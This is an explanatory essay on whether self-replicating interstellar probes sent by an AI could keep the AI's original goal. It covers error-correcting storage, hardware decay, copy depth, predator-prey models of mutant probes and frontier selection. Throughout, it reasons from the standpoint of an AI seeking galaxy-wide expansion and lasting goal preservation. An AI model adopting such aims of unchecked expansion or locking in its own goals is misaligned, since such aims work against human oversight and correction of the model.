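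Suppose a probe stores 10¹⁸ bits, which is room for about 1,250 minds of the size that the LessWrong essay on subjective relativity assumes. Suppose too that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failing on any day. With five copies, the calculation for a billion years goes like this:

1. The chance that three particular copies of a bit fail on the same day is (10⁻⁹)³, or 10⁻²⁷.
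2. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance that the vote goes wrong is about 10⁻²⁶ per bit per day.
3. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so 10¹⁸ bits go through 3.65 × 10²⁹ votes.
4. Multiplying the last two numbers gives about 3,650 expected errors.

In general, if N is an odd number of copies, m = (N + 1)/2 is the smallest majority, p is the daily chance of failure, B is the number of bits and D is the number of days, then

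expected errors ≈ C(N, m) × pᵐ × B × D

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m copies out of N.

| Copies of each bit | Same-day failures needed to corrupt the vote | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.1 trillion |
| 5 | 3 | 3,650 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.00001 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.00000000000005 |

With a single copy and no vote, each bit would fail about 365 times and nothing of the original would be left. With five copies, a few thousand errors among 10¹⁸ bits might do no harm, but one could fall in the part of the program that defines the goal. With nine copies, there would almost certainly be no errors. Even across 100 billion probes each storing this much, the expected total number of errors would be about 0.005.

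These figures also address the Nadjs' objection. Each extra pair of copies cuts the expected errors by a factor of almost 300 million, so perfect copying is unnecessary, though it might well require infinite resources.

Lukas Finnveden did a similar calculation in the comments on Forethought's essay about lock-in. Using a failure rate reported for ordinary computer memory, about 70 times lower than the one above, he found that five copies would have a 99.99% chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a billion years. To allow for larger accidents, such as an earthquake that shatters a drive, he added backups at five separate sites, for a total of 25 copies. A commenter asked whether a civilization that gave up 24/25 of its storage to redundancy would lose out to its competitors. Finnveden replied that it would need this much protection only for a few crucial files. Similarly, a probe should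 need it only for its blueprint and its goal, not for every picture it takes.

Correcting errors by repeating every bit also uses more storage than necessary. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, suggests protecting probes' data with codes that add extra bits to each block. One of his examples, the Golay code, turns 12 bits into 23 and can correct up to three errors in each block. Under the assumptions above, it would leave about 0.0003 expected errors in a billion years, far fewer than five copies would, while using less than twice the original storage.

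### Errors that strike together

All these figures come from a mathematical model that assumes errors are independent, meaning that the failure of one copy does not make the failure of another more likely. This assumption is the weakest part of the case for faithful copying. If one failure in a billion hit every copy of a bit at once, the probe would suffer one uncorrectable error a day, or 365 billion in a billion years, whether it kept five copies, nine or a thousand.

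All the memory chips could share a flaw if they came from the same batch. A burst of radiation could damage every copy if they sit side by side. A bug in the voting program or a mistaken command could write the wrong value to all nine copies. Engineers can reduce these risks by using several chip designs, keeping the copies far apart and having separately written programs count the votes. But nobody can calculate the chance of a shared flaw that nobody has thought of, and the true error rate probably depends much more on such flaws than on random failures.

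The daily vote is also an assumption. Hein and Baxter's design for a powerful AI probe had no energy source to run the AI between stars. If a probe switched its memory off for a 500-year flight and held a vote only on arrival, each copy of a bit would have 182,500 days to fail. Nine copies would then leave about 25 errors per flight. Thirteen copies would reduce this to about 0.00001, so designers could easily solve the problem if they anticipated it.

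Error correction also protects changes that the probe makes on purpose. If it rewrites its goal, the next vote will preserve the new version as faithfully as the old one. *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019), a plan by Ellery and Eiben for safe self-replicating machines on the Moon, therefore combines error correction with fixed neural weights, so that the machines cannot learn while they work. Ellery suggests much the same for interstellar probes, with their programs stored in read-only memory. A probe that has to adapt its design to local ore would need factory plans that it can change. It could still keep its goal in read-only memory, but the concepts that the goal relies on might change.

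### Kowald's error catastrophe

A probe also has to copy its hardware, which might degrade even if its software stayed perfect. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of a badly built robot arm that makes the same mistake in the arms it builds, "even with an unchanged blueprint". Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, developed the idea into an explanation for the absence of alien probes. Cutting, welding and weighing all have limited accuracy, so a slightly faulty factory builds a slightly worse one. If these errors build up over generations until replication fails, the result is called an *error catastrophe*.

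Kowald, who works on the biology of ageing, took the idea from living cells. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above that threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a steady level.

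A simplified version shows why there is a threshold. Let eₙ be the error rate of generation n, let a be the errors that even a perfect parent would make, and let b be the fraction of a parent's own errors that shows up in its offspring as well. Then

eₙ₊₁ = a + b × eₙ

If b is less than 1, the error rate levels off at a/(1 − b). For example, if a is 1% and b is 0.5, the error rate in a line of probes that starts with no errors never exceeds 2%. If b is 1 or more, errors grow until the probes no longer work.

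Kowald's own model of a probe, which he calls a toy model, is simpler and allows only for decline. A probe's ability to function, S, falls by the same proportion in every generation n:

S(n) = qⁿ

Here q is the quality of copying, and it is always less than 1. The worse a probe functions, the longer it takes to build the next one. If replication fails altogether when S drops to a level S_d, the building time T is

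T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed. Kowald chose q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425, so each copying loses 5% of function and the first takes 500 years. His stars are 5 light-years apart, and his probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each flight takes another 500 years.

| Generation | Distance from home (light-years) | Function remaining | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
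| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 225 | 9.9% | Replication fails |

Kowald's probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and 114,000 to cover the next 100. Probes that copied themselves perfectly would cover 225 light-years in 45,000 years, but Kowald's never get that far. If he is right, the Galaxy could contain many civilizations, each surrounded by a small sphere of probes that will never reach us.

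The limit of 225 light-years results from the 5% loss, which Kowald chose for illustration. In his model, replication fails after ln(S_d)/ln(q) generations. A loss of 1% per copying would allow 229 generations and a distance of more than 1,100 light-years. A loss of 0.01% would allow about 115,000 light-years, enough to cross the Galaxy. If the probes were above the threshold, as cells are, there would be no limit.

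### Would builders pay for accuracy?

Kowald grants that a stable probe is possible in principle but argues that nobody would want one. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most will care about nearby stars and quick results, and even perfect probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. Greater accuracy means more quality checks, more rejected parts and a larger factory, which all slow replication. A rational designer would therefore accept some decay in return for faster replication.

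This part of the case is conjecture about motives and building times, and Kowald's figures weaken it. Over the first 100 light-years, his decaying probes take an average of about 950 years to build each generation. A stable probe that took 900 years per copy would be much slower at first but would still cover that distance sooner. Over the first 50 light-years, the stable design would be faster if it took less than about 660 years per copy. Decay is the better choice only if the builders care about just the nearest few stars, or if stability adds a great deal of building time. Kowald's graph of building time against accuracy has no numbers on it, so we can't tell how much time stability would add.

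The premise is even weaker for an AI, because an AI that expects to last for millions of years has no reason to judge a project by an animal's lifespan. If its goals concern the whole Galaxy, saving a few centuries on each copy would lose it nearly everything it wanted. It might still choose a decaying design to limit the number of generations. Kowald's argument must also hold for every civilization that ever builds probes, because a single exception's probes would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

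*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, published in 2025, rejects Kowald's conclusion, arguing that several layers of error correction would keep a probe's program intact and so prevent an error catastrophe. This doesn't answer his argument, because the decay he describes happens without any bit changing. The paper's better reply is a proposal to maintain manufacturing quality through precise measurement and calibration, though it gives no figures for how precise they would have to be.

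Calibration could work because a factory can use atoms, rather than its parent, as the standard. If a probe cut every new ruler to match its own, small errors would accumulate over generations. It could instead measure length by the wavelength of light from a particular atom, and time by the atom's vibrations. Atoms of the same kind are identical at every star, so each generation would start from the same standard however worn its parent was. In the simplified equation above, calibration lowers b, the fraction of a parent's errors that its offspring inherit. People already make precise machines with less precise ones by measuring, correcting and measuring again. But nobody has built a self-replicating factory, so it is uncertain whether calibration would keep b below 1 for every part.

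A probe that wears out threatens a unified AI less than one whose goal changes, because a worn-out probe stops working. The more serious danger is that decaying hardware could defeat the error correction that protects the software. A faulty machine in the factory might build the same defect into all nine memory banks and the voting circuits. The errors would then no longer be independent, so voting might not correct them, and the probe's goal could change.

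### Copy depth

A probe's risk depends on its *copy depth*, the number of successive copyings that separate it from the original probe. If each copying has a chance u of changing the goal, the chance that a probe at depth n still has the original goal is (1 − u)ⁿ. Engineers can raise this chance by lowering u or by lowering n, and in principle they could lower n a great deal.

If probes hop from star to star, as is usually pictured, the depth becomes very large. At 5 light-years per hop, a lineage that crosses the Galaxy goes through 20,000 copyings. Estimates that consider only the number of probes can understate this depth. Ellery calculates that if each probe builds two more in every generation and carries on itself, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, more than enough for every star. But after 24 hops of 5 light-years, the leading probes are only 120 light-years from home. To cross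 the Galaxy in 24 generations, they would have to fly more than 4,000 light-years per hop.

The home system could instead build every probe itself and send each one directly to its star, so no probe would need to copy itself. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, expected probes that don't reproduce to come from within about 1,000 light-years. Between these extremes, the home system could send probes to hubs that would each build a large launch site and send out many more. If every site launches b probes, then n generations reach bⁿ stars. The table shows the trade-off for 100 billion stars, again with an illustrative risk of 1%, this time per copying.

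| Scheme | Launches from each site | Copy depth | Probes with the original goal | Risk per copying that would keep 99% faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything launched from home | 100 billion | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| One layer of hubs | 316,000 | 2 | 98% | 1 in 200 |
| Two layers of hubs | 4,640 | 3 | 97% | 1 in 300 |
| Each probe makes two | 2 | 37 | 69% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Star to star, at the far edge | A few | 20,000 | Almost none | 1 in 2 million |

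Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed direct launches on a far larger scale in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their scheme, a civilization surrounds its star with solar collectors and uses about six hours of the star's output to launch probes straight at the galaxies within reach. Ellery cites their work for the estimate that probes from 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us in the last two billion years at half the speed of light, which is enough time to travel a billion light-years. If probes instead spread from galaxy to galaxy, and star by star within each one, they might go through millions of generations of copying over the same distance. A directly launched probe arrives with a copy depth of one. If it then built a single large launch site and sent a probe to every star in its new galaxy, those probes would have a depth of two.

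Keeping copy depth low has drawbacks. The home system has to build an enormous number of probes, or at least a few very large launch sites, before it gets anything back, and the flights are much longer. At a hundredth of the speed of light, a direct flight across the Galaxy takes 10 million years, with no chance to stop and mine material for repairs. The star-to-star route takes 20 million years if each stop lasts 500 years, but no part has to survive a flight of more than 500 years. An AI that couldn't build very durable probes would have to accept more copying, but one that could would do better with direct launches, which are faster and lead to fewer copying errors.

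A probe's software can be fewer copyings away from the original than its hardware is. If the home system broadcast a checksum of the original program, a probe could check its own program against that instead of relying on its parent's copy. The checksum would be only a few hundred bits long, so even a very slow interstellar link could carry it. With this check, the program would effectively be one copying away from the original, even in a factory with 20,000 ancestors. This helps only if the probe is still willing to make the comparison and act on the result.

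Copy depth determines how faithful a typical probe is, but it has much less effect on whether any mutants appear. That depends on the total number of copyings, which is about 100 billion for the Galaxy under any of these schemes. If the risk per copying were one in a million, a probe at depth two would almost certainly be faithful, but there would still be around 100,000 new mutations across the Galaxy. For the expected number of mutations to be less than one, the risk would have to be below one in 100 billion. A few mutants among so many probes might not matter, unless they attacked the others or multiplied faster.

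## What happens if some probes begin to prey on others?

A self-replicating probe needs refined metal and working electronics, and at most stars it has to make them from rock. Another probe already contains both. If a mutation removed whatever stops a probe from treating its relatives as raw material, the mutant could build copies from them, probably faster than by mining. In a 2005 review of astrobiology, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that probes might evolve this way, with some becoming predators and the rest their prey.

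Chyba and Hand were writing about the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations when older ones should have had time to fill the Galaxy, if only with probes. They thought this reasoning assumed that the machines would keep behaving as designed. If some became predators, they would hold down the number of probes, as foxes hold down rabbits, and so slow their spread. Wiley describes an extended version in which a food web of probes stays in one corner of the Galaxy, chasing and eating each other. Some civilizations might also deliberately build probes to hunt those of others, an idea that *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* traces to Sagan and Newman and to a 1979 paper.

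An AI that sends out probes has a different reason to care about predators, because it needs to know whether the surviving probes would still be its own.

### Can predators catch the front?

Wiley's main objection is that the geometry of an expansion makes the probes at its edge hard to catch. Foxes can limit rabbit numbers because rabbits stop to rest and don't spend their lives running away from a single point. Probes at the edge do nearly that, leaving in all directions at top speed and stopping only to copy themselves. A pursuer could hardly intercept them between stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so it would have to catch them during a stop, but predators have to stop and copy themselves too.

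Suppose the expansion advances at an average speed v, and the first predator appears at time t₀, at a distance r₀ from home. By a later time t, the front is a distance vt from home in every direction, while the predators have spread a distance v(t − t₀) from where they began. To reach the front on the opposite side, they first have to travel r₀ back to the home star. They therefore trail that part of the front by

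vt − [v(t − t₀) − r₀] = vt₀ + r₀

The time t cancels out, so the gap never closes. If a probe on the front mutated 1,000 light-years from home, its descendants would stay 2,000 light-years behind the front on the other side. Predators that stopped less often could travel faster on average, but Wiley points out that they would overtake the prey in only one direction.

There may be no gap straight outward from the mutation. A mutant at the edge starts alongside the leading probes and could keep the originals out of the region beyond it, which Wiley calls a *predator shadow*. He concedes that enough mutants around the edge could enclose the originals completely, but replies that such mutations should be rare, and that if many civilizations send out probes, their regions will overlap and cover the Galaxy anyway. The second reply works for the Fermi paradox but doesn't help an AI, which loses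 the shadowed region even if another civilization's probes reach it.

Once the front reaches the edge of the Galaxy, the originals have nowhere left to go, and Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey. Geometry therefore protects the leading probes while there is empty space ahead of them, but not the settled stars behind.

Predators might not slow the front even if they spread faster than it does. Owen and Lewis (2001), in *How predation can slow, stop or reverse a prey invasion*, modelled the lupins that recolonized Mount St. Helens after its 1980 eruption and the plant-eating insects that followed them. In one simulation, the predators advanced at ten times the speed of the prey front and caught up with it, but did not slow it. The front's speed depended on how quickly the few individuals at its leading edge could multiply, and predators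 were scarce there. Predators could slow the front only if the prey population grew poorly at low numbers. In one such case, the front's speed fell from 0.07 to 0.04 in the model's units.

Some animal populations grow slowly when they are small, for example because the animals can't find mates. A probe needs no mate, and a lone probe has an untouched star system to itself, so it should multiply fastest then. The model is only a rough guide to probes, since its plants and insects spread at random and probes would fly to chosen stars.

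### The Lotka-Volterra equations

To estimate how many prey would survive behind the front, researchers have used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists have applied to predators and prey since the 1920s. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the rates at which they change are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Each term stands for one process:

- αx is the growth of the prey, which copy themselves from raw material at a rate α.
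- βxy is the number of prey that predators consume. It depends on how often the two meet, so doubling either population doubles the losses.
- δxy is the growth of the predators from what they consume.
- γy is the number of predators that fail. Without prey, this is the only term left in the second equation, and the predators die out.

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) illustrates the equations with α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. These numbers are arbitrary, because nobody knows the real ones, and a unit of x (prey) or y (predators) could stand for any number of probes. With these settings, predators increase when x is above 2, and prey increase when y is below 2. If both start at 3, the predators multiply and the prey decline. Once x falls below 2, the predators decline for lack of prey. The prey eventually recover, and the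 cycle repeats.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* gives the length of a predator-prey cycle as 2π√(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the characteristic times over which prey multiply and predators die off. If these were 1,000 and 10,000 years, a cycle would last about 20,000 years. Light takes five times as long to cross the Galaxy, so nothing could synchronize the cycles in distant regions, and probes would often be scarce in one region while they were abundant in another.

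The 2025 paper concludes that predation makes probe numbers oscillate and doesn't drive them extinct. This makes ecological sense, because predators with only one kind of prey starve before they can find the last of it (Lou, Tao and Wang, 2025, *Effects and biological consequences of the predator-mediated apparent competition II*). But the equations allow fractions of a probe, which can hide an extinction. If the two populations in the example started at 300 instead of 3, the prey population x would fall to about 10⁻³⁷⁵ and then recover. In reality the prey would all be gone, and the predators would soon die out too. Ecologists call this the "attofox" problem, after a population of a billionth of a billionth of a fox. Predation could therefore empty a single star system of both kinds of probe until others arrived from elsewhere.

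### Predators and prey in a network of stars

Duncan Forgan, an astrophysicist, allowed for such arrivals in a 2019 study. He joined stars in a *minimum spanning tree*, a network that links every star using the least total distance. Each star had its own predators and prey, which followed the Lotka-Volterra equations with a limit on how many prey the star could support. Both could migrate along the links. In general, the predators did not greatly reduce the number of prey. Forgan also considered predators that eat each other as well as the prey, and concluded that this would not change the outcome.

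*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* treats this as an argument against the predator hypothesis, since predation did not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we see none. The result is also fairly good for an AI, because its original probes would survive among the mutants. But it depends on the last term of the equations, −γy, which makes predators die out when they run short of prey.

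### Predators that can also mine

Chen and colleagues think that this term is misleading for probes. A fox can't live on grass, but a mutant probe comes from a line of machines built to live on rock. A mutation that made it attack other probes would be unlikely to remove its ability to mine as well. They therefore add two processes:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here Ay is the number of copies that predators make from raw material, and Bx is the number of originals that turn into predators by mutation. In the main example, A is 0.95, B is 0.01 and the other settings are as before. The table shows the growth rate per predator with and without mining, leaving out the small contribution from new mutations.

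| Prey (x) | Predators that only hunt | Predators that also mine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.80 | +1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.85 |
| 0 | −0.20 | +0.75 |

In the middle column, a shortage of prey starves the predators, and this is what saves the prey. In the right-hand column the predators go on multiplying even when there are no prey left. The extinction of the originals follows in a few steps:

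1. A is greater than γ, so the predators always multiply at a rate of at least A − γ, which is 0.75.
2. The prey increase only while α − B is greater than βy, which means while y is below 1.98.
3. The predators eventually pass that number and never fall back below it.
4. From then on the prey decline, and they decline faster as the predators multiply.

Four units of time after y reaches 2, fewer than one in a billion of the prey would be left. One unit is the time undisturbed prey would take to multiply by about 2.7.

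Chen and colleagues get the same result with the mutation term B set to 0, so a single mutation at the start is enough. The mutants win because nothing hunts them, even though they multiply more slowly on raw material alone, at a rate of 0.75 compared with 0.99 for the originals.

Ecologists have seen a similar effect in animals. Lou and colleagues describe an attempt to control Pacific mites, a pest, with predatory mites. The predators did not reduce the pest when released alone, but they did when released with Willamette mites, another plant-eating species. With a second source of food, predators can hold their usual prey at low numbers or even eliminate it.

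Chen's equations leave out distance, which amounts to assuming that any probe can meet any other. This approximation is reasonable within one star system but poor across a galaxy, so Wiley's objection still applies to the front of the expansion. If both are right, the original probes would keep spreading outward in most directions while mutants replaced them at the stars they had already settled.

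### Why a self-destruct code could backfire

Wiley's checksum would shut down a new probe after any change to its program. A looser self-destruct code could tolerate small changes. The designers could define "self" as a range of acceptable designs, and a new probe outside that range would lose the ability to gather resources. Cells do something similar when they destroy themselves because of DNA damage they can't repair.

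Chen and colleagues advise against code that would connect two otherwise separate systems, the one that recognizes other probes as relatives and the one that gathers resources. A single mutation would then be more likely to damage both. It might produce a predator that could no longer mine and had to live entirely on the original probes. In the equations this means A = 0, which brings back the cycles, or a steady balance if the predators fail often enough. Either way, the probes stop multiplying exponentially. They would rather keep the two systems independent, so that any predators that arise can also mine and will continue the expansion.

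This advice makes sense for a designer who wants as many probes as possible, of any kind. An AI that wants its own goal to survive should rank the outcomes in the opposite order, because predators that can mine drive the originals extinct, while predators that can't mine depend on the originals to survive. In one of Chen's examples, if a partly effective code left the predators unable to mine and raised their failure rate γ to 5,000, the populations would settle at about 47,600 originals for every two predators.

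The more serious weakness of a self-destruct code is that it has to work every time. In Chen's equations, a code that stops 99% of mutants cuts B to a hundredth of its value, which delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it.

Alex Ellery has proposed a limit that doesn't depend on probes recognizing their relatives. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes it as a cap on replication cycles, modelled on the limit to how many times many biological cells can divide. A mutant would inherit its parent's count, so its line would end at the same cap unless the mutation had also damaged the counter. The cap would also limit how far unmutated probes could spread. With hops of 5 light-years and a cap of 40 replications, they would stop 200 light-years from home.

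### Expansion without the original goal

In Chen's example, the mutants end up multiplying about as fast as the originals would have without mutation. Chen expects new predators to arise repeatedly among the old ones and replace them. An astronomer who could only count probes would see a successful expansion throughout. But the AI that launched the original probes might have none of them left at the stars behind the front, and it would learn of each loss only after years or millennia.

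How much of the AI's original goal would be lost depends on the mutation. The equations count probes but don't represent the mutation or the probes' goals. A mutant that had lost only the ability to recognize its relatives might still explore, build and send reports home as designed. It would have broken the AI's unity of command, but it might still share most of the AI's goal. That goal would be lost completely only if the same mutation or a later one changed it too.

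The models also offer little evidence on whether a mutant would win its first fights. Chen and colleagues define the predator as whichever population gains from their encounters, so a mutant that attacked the originals and lost would count as prey. Wiley questions the assumption that the originals are defenceless. They would vastly outnumber the first mutants and could send warnings at the speed of light. If predators travelled at a tenth of that speed, a settlement 100 light-years away would have 900 years to prepare after the warning arrived.

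Defence could also change the outcome. In the equations, the originals die out because the number of predators grows without limit, so even a small β is eventually fatal. Real star systems contain finite material. If they could support at most M predators, the originals would survive as long as βM was less than α − B, and good enough defences could make β that small. Chen and colleagues mention probes that evade enemies, defend themselves or collaborate with rivals, but leave these out of the equations. An intelligent predator might also spare neighbours that could trade with it.

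Nobody has measured B, the rate at which working probes would turn into predators. The nearest evidence comes from very small language models that reproduce by writing out the code and training data for their offspring. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) examined 20 offspring from each of three generations and found that 43 of the 60 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors that stopped them from reproducing. These models make far more errors than a probe that copies its files exactly, so their error rate doesn't indicate a probe's. But if most errors in a probe's program also stopped the copy from reproducing, B would be much lower than the rate of copying errors.

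## Does competition at the frontier reward probes that drop the original goal?

A mutant probe could replace the originals without attacking them, by reaching the next empty star first. If some lineages spread faster than others, they will eventually make up the leading edge of the expansion, a process called *frontier selection*. This would be a problem for an AI that sent out its probes for a purpose, because working towards that purpose takes time and material that a lineage could put into spreading if it dropped the purpose.

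### What selection needs

Natural selection acts on anything that copies itself, so long as the copies vary, their offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how fast they spread. Suppose one probe in a million has a mutation that makes its lineage multiply 1% faster in each generation, and that all the probes compete for the same stars. If p is the starting ratio of mutants to originals and s is the mutants' advantage, the ratio after n generations is

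p × (1 + s)ⁿ

| Generations | Mutants' share of all probes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,388 | 50% |
| 1,850 | 99% |

With hops of 5 light-years, the mutants would be in the majority after about 7,000 light-years. But if p is zero, the ratio stays at zero however many generations pass, because selection multiplies existing differences and can't create them. If error correction prevented every copying error, selection could act only on changes from learning or redesign. Selection also needs many generations to have a large effect. With a copy depth of two, as in the scheme of launching probes directly at other galaxies, a 1% advantage would raise the ratio by only 2%.

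Real probes would compete mainly with their neighbours, so the shape of the expansion matters too. Suppose a mutant appears at one point on a flat front and its lineage travels faster by a fraction s. By the time the front has advanced a distance D, the mutants have spread (1 + s)D in every direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, they hold the front for a distance w on either side of where they began:

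w = D × √((1 + s)² − 1)

A small gain in speed can win the mutants a wide stretch of territory. If they travel 1% faster, then after an advance of 10,000 light-years they lead by 100 light-years at the centre and hold about 1,400 light-years of the front on each side.

### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how colonists would behave after a long race of this kind. In his model, a *seed* is anything that can found a colony, and an *oasis* is a place with concentrated resources, such as a star. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because property rights would be hard to enforce against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and tough to make them, and how far to send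 them.

Let R be the resources a colony has when it launches, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. The expected number of surviving seeds is

G = R/(C × A)

Staying longer raises R, and therefore G, but slows the lineage. If a colony stays for a time t and its seeds fly a distance x at speed v, the lineage advances at an average speed of x/(t + x/v).

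Hanson proved that G falls to 1 at a stable leading edge. Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every 10 years. Its seeds fly 5 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, and one in 1,024 survives. After ten doublings, or 100 years, the colony can launch 1,024 seeds and expect one to survive.

| What each colony does | Years at the oasis | Expected survivors | Average speed (% of light speed) |
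|---|---|---|---|
| Launches as soon as it can expect one survivor | 100 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Waits until it can expect two | 110 | 2 | 3.13 |
| Spends 10 years building a telescope, then launches | 110 | 1 | 3.13 |

When the fastest lineage has covered 10,000 light-years, the other two have covered 9,375. The lineage that waits for two survivors has more descendants, but the best stars are already taken when they arrive. The lineage that builds the telescope is equally far behind, even though the telescope may have been the original reason for sending the probes.

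The race also favours putting many resources into protecting seeds. If tougher seeds halved the risk per light-year, the colony in the example would need to launch only 32 seeds instead of 1,024, so it would be worth using up to 32 times as many resources on each. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences would try to catch up with the front and have little interest in building lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

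The mathematics is sound but depends on strong assumptions. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped changing, that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine what happens at the edge, that the colonists' values differ or mutate enough to become different, and that colonies are free to act on them. Distance would give an AI's probes that freedom, but identical copies would start the race with the same values.

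### When coordination comes too late

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter about life in a million years, discussed how colonists might avoid the race. If a strong, stable government kept all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years, and each colonist kept its neighbours and descendants from varying more widely, that personality would set the pattern of colonization. For example, colonists who all wanted to expand slowly would do so.

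Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send later, more advanced ships to overrun a colony that breaks the rules. This gets harder as progress slows, because the leading ships then have a head start and technology as good as any pursuer's. Once the colonists are numerous, distant and varied enough in personality, threats and rewards from the centre can no longer affect what happens at the frontier. An AI would therefore need to settle its probes' goals before the first fast ones left.

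Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution cites Hanson's model and concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. Bostrom worried that agents that do nothing but work and multiply could displace those that value play, art or friendship. A local power could protect the gentler agents within its borders by taxing their competitors or banning the most dangerous kinds. But this would make it less productive than rivals without such policies, so selection would resume between powers. A singleton could keep these policies without being outcompeted because it has no outside rivals.

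In Bostrom's account, agents can be outcompeted without going extinct. The agents he wants to protect might remain just as numerous but hold an ever smaller share of all resources, which he would still regard as a disaster. This is probably a more relevant danger at the frontier than extinction. The original probes could keep every star they had settled and still lose most of the universe to faster ones.

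Bostrom thought that preventing new variants would not be enough, because at least some people already want to multiply as fast as possible, and they would take over even if nobody else changed. An AI that sends out copies of itself can make sure that none of the first probes has such a goal. If it controls all the launches, it therefore has a better chance of preventing an evolutionary race than a human civilization does.

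### What it costs to carry a goal

A probe can keep its original goal and still compete at the frontier. It can store the goal as instructions, spread as fast as any rival, and start acting on the instructions once no places are left to claim.

The instructions would take up very little room. A self-replicating probe already needs star maps, factory plans and an AI to run the mission. Suppose that its goal adds one part in a billion to this data, and that data storage accounts for a thousandth of whatever determines its speed. The goal then slows the probe by one part in a trillion. While a lineage without the goal travels 10 billion light-years, the faithful lineage falls behind by

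10,000,000,000 × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light-years

This is less than four days' travel at the speed of light. Ordinary differences in the spacing of stars, or a single collision with a grain of dust, would matter far more. The formula for a flat front implies that a mutant without the goal would hold only about 14,000 light-years of the front on each side after all that time, less than the width of one galaxy.

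No probe can reach a galaxy beyond the cosmic event horizon, so competition at the frontier would end long before the small penalty for keeping the goal became important. The lineage without the goal would be a trillion light-years ahead only after a trillion trillion light-years of travel.

The one part in a trillion is a guess, but it could be a million times too low without changing the conclusion much. A penalty of one part in a million would mean losing 10,000 light-years over the same distance. The plan works only if faithful probes hold a large share of the frontier when the race begins, because a lineage that merely keeps pace does not increase its share. They must also be patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else for billions of years and then stop. Patience is rare in people, but designers may be able to program it into a machine.

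Besides storing the original goal, a faithful probe has to guard against drift and obey any restraints the goal imposes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, points out that agents that don't care if their values drift don't have to spend resources preventing it, and that less cautious agents may move faster even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A probe that inspects its offspring for a year before releasing them, in a cycle of 150 years, advances about 0.7% more slowly than one that doesn't. A probe that may not contaminate planets might have to pass over some of the best ones. These checks and restraints hold a probe back much more than storing the goal does, so selection would probably remove them first, and the goal might then change because nothing was protecting it.

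Postponing the goal creates a similar problem. If the goal does not affect a probe's behaviour during the race, damage to it does not either, so a lineage with a damaged goal spreads just as well. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their sight over many generations, partly because blindness no longer puts them at a disadvantage. Selection would neither favour losing the goal nor help preserve it, so its survival over 20,000 copyings would depend on error correction alone.

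### Rivals that burn everything

Faithful probes might also lose because they care what happens to the resources they use. Carlsmith describes the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which says that agents with good values are at no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. A utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips would compete in the same way and differ only in how they used the resources they won. He doubts this holds against "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while even the paperclip maker would hesitate because it could have turned that galaxy into paperclips.

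A simple model shows when this hesitation matters. Suppose an AI and a rival each own half a galaxy and compete for unclaimed territory worth V galaxies. Each burns some of what it owns, and they divide the territory in proportion to how much they burned. If the AI burns c and its rival burns b, the AI ends up with

(0.5 − c) + V × c/(c + b)

If V is 1 and both want to keep resources for later, each does best to burn 0.25. Each still gets half the territory but has wasted half of what it owned. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about preventing such waste, since both sides would gain from an agreement not to race. No such agreement is possible with a locust, because it likes burning resources. In the model it burns everything it has, so b = 0.5, and the AI's best reply depends on how much territory is left.

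| Unclaimed territory (galaxies) | Share of its own resources the AI should burn | Share of the territory it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 42% |
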